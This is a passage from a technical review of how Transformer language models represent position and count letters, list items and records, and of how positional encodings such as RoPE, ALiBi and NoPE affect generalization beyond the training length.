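The share rises from 12% to 21% between the first and second words, from 45% to 49% between the sixth and seventh, and by only one percentage point between the twentieth and twenty-first. If models count words this way, they could represent "the third word of the fifth sentence" but not "word 98". Claude's counting heads also restart at every line break.

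The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which Nanda points out. The word's place was correlated with its token index, and the probe could also have used the fact that a word-final token that begins with a space is a one-token word. He did not test whether GPT-2 uses the information, and he did not record the probe's overall accuracy.

Gurnee and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents counts of other units in a similar way. On large tables, probes for row and column numbers lie on a curve like the one for character counts.

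### Counting letters inside tokens

An estimate of a line's length can be off by a few characters, but a letter count has to be exact and depends on knowing how each token is spelled. GPT-4o, for example, reads "strawberry" as three tokens, and the last one, "berry", contains two of the three r's. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate.

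One way to separate spelling from counting is to keep the string the same and change how it splits into tokens. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) did this with strings of 30 to 40 letters. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy at counting the letter a was 8.4% with one split and 24.0% with another. Tokenization made a large difference, but most answers were still wrong with the better split, so it can't be the only cause.

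In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the other causes inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They had the models state directly how often a letter occurs in a word, in a test where the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

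Yet probes could recover letter counts from the models' early and middle layers, even for words absent from the probes' training data. Datta and colleagues then tracked the probability of the right answer through the layers and found that a few components near the end, mostly feed-forward networks, lowered it. The larger models showed the same pattern. Probe results alone would be weaker evidence, because a probe is trained separately and may combine spelling information that the model never adds up.

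*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", and gives evidence that companies explicitly trained them on this question. In November 2025, its tests still found errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini on made-up or misspelled words. The researchers searched for such errors and reported a selection, so these examples don't indicate an error rate, and several generations of models have appeared since.

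### Counting the items of a list in one pass

A model doesn't need to know how words are spelled to count the words in a list. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open chat models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets, asking for the number of items as a single integer. The items were common English words in one version and random strings of letters and digits in another, which took about four times as many tokens per item. The table shows five of the models.

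| Model | Common words correct | Random strings correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | count too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | nearby even number for an odd count |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | count too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | nearby even number for an odd count |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | a few mid-sized numbers |

All seven models did better on the random strings, so splitting items into more tokens did not make counting harder. Random strings may have been easier because they are more distinctive than common words.

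The errors also don't seem to come from a signal that fades with length. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of lists of 11, then recovered at 12. A gradual loss of attention weight on each item would not cause that drop and recovery.

The model's internal state usually contained the correct count even when its answer was wrong. A probe on the vector that the model uses to produce its answer recovered the true count for 85% to 96% of the lists that the model got wrong, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe worked only for list lengths within its training range, so it did not detect a general counter.

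Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward network. On held-out lists where the two Qwen models had miscounted an odd number of items, this fixed 20% to 25% of the errors. It fixed only 5.5% for Gemma, even though Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. When they applied the change to all lists, it corrected 84 of Qwen's answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

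*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes failures at counting repeated tokens to an internal count that doesn't reach the output. It is less certain that the readable count is the one the model uses. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found a readable count at every depth tested in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Changing this count at the last token hardly ever altered the answer, but shifting it at all the item positions in the middle layers did in three of the models. Those three models therefore seem to collect the count from the items before the last token receives it.

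### Counting items spread through a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 groups of open models to count them. When the models did not write out their reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the two models examined closely, certain heads attended to most of the records at once just before the model answered. Switching off these heads changed Qwen's count by 55% on average, compared with 4% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

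The heads collect imprecise information. The last token of each record roughly encodes how many records have appeared so far, and a probe can predict that number with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen. For numbers from 1 to 10, this still leaves an error of nearly one record. When Shan and colleagues assigned each vector to the number whose average vector was closest, only 46% of the assignments were right. As with Claude's character count, R² can be high even when neighbouring numbers are often confused.

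When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy over all lengths and counts rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, because they could list the records one by one. Accuracy still fell when many records were spread over a long passage.

### What frontier models get right

Yehudai and colleagues' four small models often miscounted lists of up to 30 numbers, but the strongest models are now far more reliable on short tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 elementary questions. The tasks include reversing or editing strings, tracking objects through a series of moves and counting objects in pictures. They chose questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had answered incorrectly, and most of the 18 models were released later.

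The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people with pen and paper got 91% on the 136 questions from which the researchers derived the rest. The models did worse on a test of consistency, in which the researchers sorted the questions into groups of four close variants and required four correct answers to each variant. The top five models passed an average of 86% of the groups. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so reading and manipulating short texts is no longer the main weakness.

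Long rows of identical items are harder. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count the a's in a comma-separated row, with tools switched off. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518. The table shows models they tested both with and without written reasoning.

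| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Dai and Fan's catalogue runs to August 2026 and does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is much larger than that, so newer and generally stronger models are not always better at this task.

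Across 77 models tested with and without written reasoning, the median effect of reasoning on counting capacity was zero. This doesn't contradict Shan and colleagues' results, because their records differ from one another, so a model can list them by content, but it can't use content to tell identical items apart.

Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§). Token boundaries explain little of such differences. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, the number of tokens per item accounted for only 1% of the variation in counting performance within each model.

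In a row of identical items, a model can also get the count from the row's length alone. Dai and Fan separated counting from measuring length in the six open models by mixing the target item with others. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts that the same models handled reliably in uniform rows. Part of their success on uniform rows may therefore come from measuring length.

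Errors beyond a model's capacity are often systematic. Past its capacity of 352, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, 32 of which were exactly 100 too low. When the prompt asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests on rows of up to 479 items. It thus kept track of the units even when its total was off by a hundred. A code that repeats every ten items could produce this pattern, but so could counting in groups during the written reasoning that this model always produces before it answers.

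## What happens beyond the training length

A Transformer can be perfectly accurate at the lengths it was trained on and fail on slightly longer inputs. Vaswani and colleagues hoped in 2017 that sinusoidal encodings would avoid this, because the formula gives a code for every position, while a learned table only covers positions up to a fixed length. But a longer input can differ from the training inputs in three ways, and the formula helps with only one.

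Suppose a model trained on inputs of up to 16 tokens receives one of 48. The model's weights have never processed the codes for positions from index 16 onwards. Many distances are also new, since no training input contained two tokens more than 15 places apart. Counts are larger too, so attention is spread over more tokens, and a model that reports a quantity may have to report one that never occurred in training. RoPE and ALiBi add no position codes, so they avoid the first problem, but new distances and larger counts still affect them. Either can cause failures without the other, as Nevermann and Gros found for distances and Chang and Bisk for counts.

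### Copying the token a fixed distance back

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, reduced the problem to a task that depends only on position. Given a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, the model must return the token *K* places before the last one. Training inputs had 8 to 16 tokens, and test inputs had up to 48. The model was a single attention head of width 64 with no feed-forward network, so it could do little except choose a position and copy the token there.

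For *K* = 1, models with RoPE and models with learned absolute encodings both reached 100% accuracy within the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models with learned encodings dropped to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. RoPE declined slowly and still scored 83% at 48 tokens. For *K* = 2, RoPE stayed at 100%.

The learned encodings fail because the vectors they need for index 16 and above take no part in any training computation. Their gradients are zero at every step, so they keep their random starting values. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, they fade towards zero instead. At 48 tokens, the last token and the token to copy both have untrained vectors, so the scores don't identify the right token.

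Beyond the training length, the head attends to a fixed position in the trained range. With strong weight decay and *K* = 2, that position was usually around index 13, the correct answer for the longest training input. Singh and colleagues also tried stretching the trained table, reusing its last trained row and rescaling the indices, but accuracy stayed at chance. Other researchers have proposed randomizing positions during training, which gives the later rows a gradient.

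Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model, with two layers and four heads, trained to output the token three places back at every position. With RoPE, the model was still perfect at 48 tokens. With learned encodings, it scored 66%, 51% and 37% at 24, 32 and 48 tokens, close to the share of positions within the training range (67%, 50% and 33%). The model with learned encodings was thus accurate up to the 16th token and near chance after that.

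### Why RoPE's rule carries over

In RoPE, the attention score depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens, whatever the trained weights. A head therefore gives the same token two places back the same score in a 48-token input as in a 12-token input. In Singh and colleagues' RoPE models, the most attended distance was the correct one in every run and at every length.

This property alone does not guarantee success, because a longer input also contains distances that never occurred in training, and one of these could get a higher score than the target. Averaged over the tokens' content, the score at distance *d* is a sum of waves, one per coordinate pair. If training lines up all the waves at the target distance *K*, the sum is

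$$s(d)=\sum_i r_i\cos\big((d-K)\,\theta_i\big),\qquad r_i\ge 0.$$

When the waves line up, every cosine equals 1 at *d* = *K*, so no other distance can score higher in an input of any length. When they do not, the target scores below the maximum, and a distance not seen in training may score higher. The trained heads were close to alignment. The cosine similarity between the actual and ideal query directions was 0.83 for *K* = 2 and 0.87 for *K* = 3.

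A version of the model without softmax shows that the alignment matters. It had the same rotations, so its scores still depended only on distance, and it reached 96% on 16-token inputs but 7% on 48-token inputs. Training fixed its scores at 16 distances, but 32 frequencies can fit those 16 values in many ways, and the fit that training found gave wrong scores at longer distances. The waves lined up in the model with softmax, but Singh and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent always aligns them.

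The weaker result for *K* = 1 has a similar explanation. The averaged score peaks at the current token instead of the previous one, and the head uses the current token's content to lower that token's score. GPT-2's early previous-token heads also suppress the current token in this way.

### Attention dilution

Even when the right token keeps the highest score, its share of the attention falls as the input grows. Let φ(*d*) be the average score at distance *d*. The softmax gives the target the weight

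$$a(L)=\frac{e^{\varphi(K)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{L-1}e^{\varphi(d)}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{d\ne K}e^{\varphi(d)-\varphi(K)}}=\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. Each additional token adds a positive term to the sum, so the target's weight can only fall. If every competitor scores at least μ below the target, $\bar r$ is at most $e^{-\mu}$, which sets a lower limit on the weight.

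The measured weights follow this law fairly well. For *K* = 2, Singh and colleagues measured a margin of μ = 2.3, so each competitor gets at most a tenth of the target's weight. At 48 tokens this guarantees the target only 17% of the attention, but its actual weight was 69%, down from 83% at 16 tokens, because most competitors score far lower than the strongest one. Fitting the formula to the measurements gives a weight of

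$$a(L)\approx\frac{1}{1.06+0.0067\,(L-1)}.$$

If the fit held at 1,000 tokens, the target would receive about 13% of the attention weight. For *K* = 1, where the head relies on suppressing the current token, the target's weight is diluted about three times as fast, and the fitted weight at 48 tokens is 54%.

Accuracy can stay perfect for a while as the target's weight falls, because the rest of the attention is spread over many different tokens. The head still returns the right answer as long as the target's value stands out in the mixture. Wider heads have more frequencies and sharper peaks, so their attention dilutes more slowly. At 48 tokens, a head of width 16 with *K* = 2 scored 41%, while heads of width 64 and 128 scored 100%. Splitting a width of 64 among four heads lowered the target's weight at 48 tokens from 69% to 30%.

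Singh and colleagues ran the same task with ALiBi and a T5-style bias, whose scores also depend on position only through distance. ALiBi copied the previous token with 97% accuracy but reached only 11% to 13% for *K* = 2, because it kept attending to the previous token. Its penalty makes the score a linear function of distance, so the score is highest at one of the two ends. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove that such a head cannot single out a token between the ends by position alone. To copy the previous token, it has to lower the current token's score by some other means. This workaround is unreliable, since Han and colleagues' one-head ALiBi models reached at most 80% accuracy on the previous-token task even at the training lengths.

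The T5-style bias could learn any of the distances, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% as the input grew. All distant tokens share one bias, so each additional token takes the same amount of attention from the target.

Dilution and untrained positions cause different failures. An encoding that depends on distance gets gradually worse, at a rate that depends on the model's width, while a learned table fails at the first position it was not trained on. However, the task is very simple because it always uses the same short distance, unlike most real tasks.

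### Ten tasks with five encodings

The best-known comparison on harder tasks found an advantage for models without position encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained decoder-only models (those with a causal mask) of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying and reversing lists of words, addition, sorting, parity and following short commands. For most tasks, the models trained on problems of length up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

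"The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers" tested sinusoidal encodings, RoPE, ALiBi, T5's bias and NoPE. It left out learned tables, which cannot produce a vector for an unseen position. On most tasks, all five schemes were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer problems, NoPE had the best average rank over the ten tasks and did as well as or better than T5's bias. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal encodings generalized poorly.

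"Attention Is All You Need" suggested in 2017 that sinusoidal encodings might let models handle sequences longer than those seen in training. The formula supplied a code for every position, but the models still failed on longer sequences. RoPE's low ranking is consistent with its success at copying from a fixed distance, because in tasks such as copying a list, the distance to the source grows with the length of the list.

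Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a NoPE model can recover each token's index in its first layer and use it in later layers to compute attention scores that depend on distance. For example, the query (1, −*n*) and the key (*m*, 1) have the dot product *m* − *n*. The proof shows only that this is possible, so they also compared the attention patterns of trained models. NoPE's patterns were most similar to those of T5's bias and least similar to those of sinusoidal encodings and RoPE. Models with NoPE or T5's bias attended to both near and distant tokens, while models with ALiBi focused on recent ones.

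An average rank does not show how large the differences between the schemes were, and a scheme can come first on a task that no scheme solves. The longest problems were only twice the training length, and NoPE's position signal fades as inputs get longer.

### What later studies confirmed and disputed

According to *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025), the finding that causal models work without position encodings dates back to language models from 2019, though relative encodings often still improve performance in practice. Nevermann and Gros also found that using no position encoding (NoPE) worked best for copying over distances not seen in training.

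This advantage does not hold on every task. *TRA* (2025), which proposes a new form of attention, found that NoPE fails on longer inputs when the model has to copy a string or continue a repeated pattern. The paper's explanation is that a NoPE model locates tokens relative to an anchor, such as the start token, and the anchor's share of the attention becomes too diluted as the input grows. NoPE also failed completely on longer inputs in a third task, where several possible anchors lie close together.

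*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on short inputs for a main task and longer inputs for a related auxiliary task. The ability to handle long inputs carried over to the main task better with RoPE than with NoPE. This could help explain why RoPE does well in large language models, which train on many related tasks of different lengths at once.

### The best encoding depends on the task

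Altabaa and colleagues compared the most schemes, training models with nine encodings on sizes up to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256. The nine were NoPE with and without a start token, sinusoidal encodings, RoPE, a rescaled version of RoPE called YaRN, ALiBi, T5's bias and two other learned relative schemes. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of five training runs produced a model that scored at least 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing.

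By this standard, models extrapolated to size 256 on simple questions about a whole string, such as whether it contains any ones or a majority of ones. On other tasks, only some encodings worked. Relative schemes did best at continuing a pattern that appeared earlier, and only 5 of the 27 combinations of encoding and model size reached size 256. Only a learned relative scheme reached this size when the model had to find an edge in a list of graph edges. This scheme uses the same vector for all distances above 16, so its success didn't test unfamiliar vectors, since even a distance of 200 uses one already adjusted in training.

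Sinusoidal encodings, which did badly in Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, did best at looking up a list item by its index. But the requested index was always among the first 20, even in lists of 256, so longer lists added tokens to ignore but no new indices to look up. The result shows that sinusoidal codes can resist this dilution, but not that a model can use codes it has not trained on.

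Choosing the right encoding sometimes helped more than training directly on long inputs. For brackets nested to any depth, RoPE models that trained and tested on the same size succeeded only up to size 64, while the one NoPE run that extrapolated reached size 256. With nesting limited to four levels, direct training worked better. RoPE models learned every size up to 256 when they trained on it, but no combination of encoding and model size extrapolated from 32 to 256.

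Altabaa and colleagues' results require only one successful run, so they show that training can find a solution, but not how often it does. The researchers know of no theory that predicts which encoding will suit a task.

### Which tasks a single head can extrapolate on

Han and colleagues offer such a theory for a single attention head. They consider tasks in which the head must attend to a particular position, regardless of the tokens, and ask whether a head that does this correctly at one length will still do so at a longer one. The table lists the three kinds of target they distinguish, with the results for one-head models.

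| Target | Example | RoPE | Learned table | Sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | previous token | extrapolates | fails | fails, though a solution exists |
| Fixed index | first token | fails, though a solution exists | extrapolates | extrapolates |
| Distance that grows with length | copying the first half of the input | fails | fails | fails |

Here, a "learned table" reuses the last trained vector for all positions past the training range. Otherwise, a later token would query with an untrained vector and might not find even the first token.

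RoPE and ALiBi fail on growing distances because of how they score attention. Suppose the score depends only on distance and is highest at a single distance, *c*. Every token with at least *c* tokens before it then attends *c* places back. To copy the first half of an input of *n* tokens, each output token must attend *n*/2 places back, so every copied token is wrong once the input is longer than 2*c*. A model with several layers can avoid this limit by using content to find tokens, and Han and colleagues report that models do extrapolate on a task of this kind where position alone fails.

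The theory was tested by fitting only the position part of a head on inputs of 20 tokens and checking where the head attends on longer inputs. The share of new positions where it attends correctly is the predicted accuracy, which was compared with the accuracy of fully trained models using five encodings on seven tasks. The predicted accuracy was 100% for six of the 35 combinations and at most 36% for the rest. The trained one-head models extrapolated on exactly those six.

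This agreement is not very impressive, because most combinations were easy to predict and Han and colleagues say their score predicts no better than the general rules in the table. The score does add a derivation of those rules. However, it overestimated accuracy at lengths just beyond training. For sinusoidal encodings and the previous token, it predicted 50% accuracy at 40 tokens, but the trained models reached 14%.

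### A solution can exist without training finding it

For two entries in the table, a solution exists but the model fails. The sinusoidal case bears most directly on the hope of 2017. A head that rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle finds the previous token, and Han and colleagues confirm that it works at all lengths. But when they fitted a head on 20 tokens, it learned a different matrix, which was right for the training positions but attended to the previous token at only 45% of the new positions in a 60-token input and 34% in a 128-token input.

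Sinusoidal encodings extrapolate past the training length, as Vaswani and colleagues intended, but the learned weights that read them do not. Many weight matrices give the right answer on short inputs, and nothing in the training data favours the one that works at every length. For example, a low-frequency sine-cosine pair barely rotates over 20 tokens, so its sine is almost a straight line. An attention head may rely on this line to tell positions apart, and its scores will be wrong on longer inputs, where the sine bends.

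The same happens with RoPE when the head must attend to the first token. RoPE's slowest wave keeps rising for about 8,800 tokens in Han and colleagues' example, so a head that used only this wave would score the most distant token highest. The fitted head did not use this wave. It was right for 80% of the new positions at 30 tokens, 40% at 40 tokens and 20% at 60 tokens. That is eight positions each time, so the head stopped working shortly after the training length.

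### Looking up an index at ten times the training length

Training may not find a solution even when one exists, so it matters how rare good solutions are. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure this rarity as the share of all weight settings, within fixed limits, that solve a task for every input of length *n*. If the share shrinks quickly as *n* grows, a model that has learned the task at short lengths probably won't solve it at long ones.

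One study tested a one-layer model on Majority, Parity and two lookup tasks on bit strings. The First task is to output the first bit, and the Index task is to output the bit at a given position. The model was trained on lengths up to 51 and tested on lengths up to 511. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Share of weight settings that solve length *n* | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
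|---|---|---|
| First | constant | 100% |
| Majority | proportional to 1/(*n* log *n*) | 83% |
| Index | proportional to 1/*n*³ | 60% |
| Parity | zero for long inputs | not trained |

Dilution does not explain the low score on Index, because Zhu and Chiang multiply all attention scores by log *n*. If every competitor scores at least μ below the target, the competitors' combined weight relative to the target is then at most

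$$n\,e^{-\mu\log n}=n^{1-\mu},$$

which vanishes for long inputs when μ is above 1.

The difficulty lies in the aim of the head. Their position encoding gives the token at index *j* the two numbers *j* and *j*². To look up index *k*, a head can use the score 2*jk* − *j*², which is highest at *j* = *k*. Trained weights are never exactly right. Suppose small errors ε and η change the score to

$$2(1+\varepsilon)\,jk-(1+\eta k)\,j^2.$$

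The highest score is then at about *j* = *k* + ε*k* − η*k*². With ε = 0.005 and η = 0, the head is off by a quarter of a position at index 50 and still returns the right bit, but at index 500 it is off by two and a half positions and returns the wrong one. For the error to stay within half a position up to index *n*, ε must be smaller than about 1/(2*n*) and η smaller than about 1/(2*n*²). The acceptable ranges of the two weights therefore shrink like 1/*n* and 1/*n*², and their product gives the 1/*n*³ in the table.

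Two further results support this explanation. Across 100 trained models, those with smaller errors of these two kinds were more accurate on longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang also changed the model to stop one of these errors from growing with *k*², and accuracy at 511 tokens rose from 60% to 85%.

Majority also needs precision, but small errors often don't change the answer. If the boundary between "more ones" and "more zeros" is off by 1% of the input length, the error is half a token at length 51 and about five tokens at length 511. In about 17% of random 511-bit strings, the number of ones falls between the halfway point and a boundary five tokens away, which matches the observed error rate.

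The share of good weight settings does not fully determine how well trained models do. With a sinusoidal code, the share for Majority shrinks faster, yet the trained models did slightly better (87.5%). Training does not pick weights at random, so it can favour rare solutions. The sinusoidal model scored 50% on Index, but it had a single frequency and its codes very nearly repeat every 44 tokens, so this result is weak evidence about encodings with hundreds of frequencies. Language models also do not use Zhu and Chiang's encoding, the pair of numbers *j* and *j*².

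### How long the training inputs must be

Training on longer inputs can avoid extrapolation, but it takes more computation, so it matters whether a few long examples help more than many short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, answer this for NoPE models that round every number to a fixed format. They prove that if two such models give the same outputs on all inputs up to a certain length *C*, they give the same outputs on inputs of any length. So if some model of this kind can solve a task at every length, any such model that solves it perfectly up to length *C* also solves it at every length.

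When the model sees only a random sample of *N* strings of up to *K* symbols, the bound on its error at longer lengths is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\cdot a_C(K)},$$

where $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* tries that each succeed with probability one over the number of symbols. For strings of two symbols and *C* = 15, this is the chance of at least 15 heads in *K* coin tosses. It is 1 in 32,768 for 15 tosses and 57% for 30, so by this bound doubling the length of the training strings replaces a roughly 19,000-fold increase in their number. Once the strings are well past *C*, making them longer adds little and more examples help more. Henry and colleagues' experiments, with test strings five times as long as the training strings, support the prediction that longer strings can be the better use of a fixed number of training tokens.

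The length *C* is too large to serve as a guarantee for real models. Henry and colleagues show that any bound of this type must grow at least in proportion to both the number of layers and the number of values the number format can represent (about 65,000 for a 16-bit format). The result also doesn't cover exact counting without an upper limit, because a model in this class behaves like a finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left. It can distinguish counts only up to some maximum, however long its training inputs are.

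## Position schemes proposed as remedies

Longer inputs bring position codes that the model did not see in training, larger distances between tokens and larger counts, and researchers have changed position encodings to handle these. Much of their evidence is low perplexity, which a model can achieve on a long text while ignoring its distant parts, so copying, addition and counting are stricter tests.

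### Training on more positions than the input has

The simplest remedy is to shift the positions at random during training. *SHAPE* (Kiyono et al., 2021) adds a random offset of 0 to 500 to the indices used to compute the sinusoidal encodings. A 30-token sentence might occupy indices 0 to 29 in one training step and 412 to 441 in another, so the model can't rely on absolute indices and has to learn from the differences between them. At test time the offset is zero.

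They tested this on English-to-German translation, using the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. They joined ten sentences into one input, then moved the first sentence to the end. With ordinary sinusoids, the score for the moved sentence fell from 28.8 to 20.7. With shifted positions, it fell only from 28.5 to 27.1. When the training sentences had at most 50 tokens and the test included longer ones, the shifted model scored 29.8, against 29.2 for ordinary sinusoids and 29.9 for a learned relative encoding. Shifting positions made the model much less dependent on absolute position, but translation scores provide little evidence about whether it tracks positions exactly.

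Starting the position indices at a random value trains more position codes but adds no new distances between tokens. Chang and Bisk used this method, and their models counted modulo 10 at twice the training length but could not count past 50.

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) trains models on larger distances as well by spreading out the position numbers. For an input of *n* tokens, the method draws *n* different integers between 1 and 2,048, sorts them and assigns them in order. "The red fox jumps" might get positions 112, 640, 655 and 1,930. Any of the usual encodings can then be computed from these numbers.

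This keeps the order of the tokens but discards the exact distances. Neighbours are on average about 50 positions apart in a 40-token input and about 4 apart in a 500-token input. A span of 500 positions may contain three tokens or twenty, so a head can't use the position difference alone to find the token two places back.

Ruoss and colleagues trained models without a causal mask on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols for six of the tasks, before and after randomizing the positions. "Relative" is a 2019 scheme that puts the distance between two tokens into the attention score. Guessing gives 50% on every task shown except sorting, where it gives 20%.

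| Task | Sinusoidal | RoPE | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one missing symbol in a string written twice | 51 → 53 | 57 → 89 | 54 → 100 |
| Reverse a string | 51 → 76 | 52 → 70 | 58 → 95 |
| Write a string twice | 51 → 72 | 51 → 69 | 52 → 75 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50 → 64 | 50 → 60 | 54 → 65 |
| Sort symbols of five kinds | 30 → 100 | 31 → 100 | 92 → 100 |
| Parity | 51 → 53 | 51 → 52 | 52 → 52 |

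The first task requires finding the symbol that matches the missing one, and the distance to it grows with the length of the string. Sorting requires comparing counts, since the *k*-th output symbol depends on how many symbols of each kind the input contains. Accuracy on parity stayed at chance. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so poor position codes can't explain that failure.

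These scores are the best of 30 training runs per task and measure accuracy per symbol. If errors were independent, a model that gets 95% of symbols right would reverse fewer than 1% of 100-symbol strings without a mistake. The method also requires choosing the highest position in advance. Its main practical advantage is faster training. On the missing-symbol task, the relative scheme with random positions passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than the same scheme trained directly on strings of up to 500 symbols.

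### Positions between whole numbers

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed the limit on the number of positions by drawing fractions instead of integers. Training gives the tokens sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. At test time the positions are evenly spaced,

$$p_i=\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\mathrm{tr}},\,n_{\mathrm{in}})},$$

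where $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the training length and $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the length of the input. The model multiplies these values by 1,000 and feeds them to sinusoids, RoPE or ALiBi.

If the training inputs have 20 tokens and the test input has 40, the test positions are 25 apart, while the training positions were about 48 apart on average. But the training gaps are random, and about 40% of them are shorter than 25. For a 200-token input the spacing is 5, and about 10% of training gaps are that short. No training input consists entirely of such short gaps, though, so the match between test and training inputs gets worse as inputs grow.

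The tests used six of the tasks from Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison and counted only fully correct answers. On a copying task, models using sinusoidal codes with random fractions were right about 80% of the time at twice the training length. Models using NoPE, the best scheme in the earlier comparison, were right only about 20% of the time at one and a half times the training length. Models trained more slowly with random integers, which also did worse with RoPE.

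An ablation shows that the gain depends on the training and test positions following the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. With RoPE, the method scored 83.7% on copying at unseen lengths. Drawing the training positions from a bell curve while keeping the test positions evenly spaced lowered the score to 0.0%. Reshaping the test positions to fit the same bell curve raised it back to 81.9%.

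The benefit for ordinary text was much smaller. GPT-2-sized models answered commonsense questions from seven datasets. On questions longer than the training window, their average accuracy was 35.8% with random fractions and 34.5% without. Shimizu and colleagues note that performance still declines as inputs get longer, and their models had only about 100 million parameters.

Another drawback of fitting more tokens into a fixed range is that neighbouring positions get closer together. At 10,000 tokens they are only 0.1 apart, so RoPE's fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 0.1 radians from one token to the next, compared with 1 radian under ordinary indexing.

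### A penalty that grows with distance

ALiBi uses no position codes. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced it in *Train Short, Test Long* so that a model could train on short inputs and run on long ones, and measured success by perplexity. They first showed that sinusoidal encodings don't meet this goal. A model trained on 512-token inputs from Wikipedia improved for about 20 extra tokens, stayed level up to 50 and then got worse.

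An ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 19.73 on inputs of that length and 18.40 on inputs of 3,072 tokens. A sinusoidal model trained on 3,072 tokens did slightly worse, at 18.67. In a larger test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, ALiBi models trained on 1,024 tokens slightly beat a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048 tokens on 2,048-token inputs, while using 11% less training time and memory. Their perplexity was lowest at about twice the training length and remained good up to 10,000 tokens.

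The penalty explains both this stability and its limits. If all tokens match a query equally well, the softmax denominator for a head with slope *m* is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{n-1} e^{-md}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-e^{-m}}.$$

Press and colleagues used slopes from 1/2 to 1/256, for which the upper limits are 2.5 and 257. Even the head with the smallest slope spreads its attention over the equivalent of at most about 257 tokens, however long the input, so attention dilution cannot grow without limit. But that head gives a token 1,000 places back only 2% of the weight of an equally good match at the current position, and a token 10,000 places back about 10⁻¹⁷ of that weight.

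An ALiBi model can therefore maintain its perplexity by largely ignoring distant text. A retrieval test in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. At twice its training length, the ALiBi model found a value hidden under a given key in none of 500 trials. Singh and colleagues found that ALiBi also can't single out a token two places back by position alone.

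### Slowing RoPE's rotations

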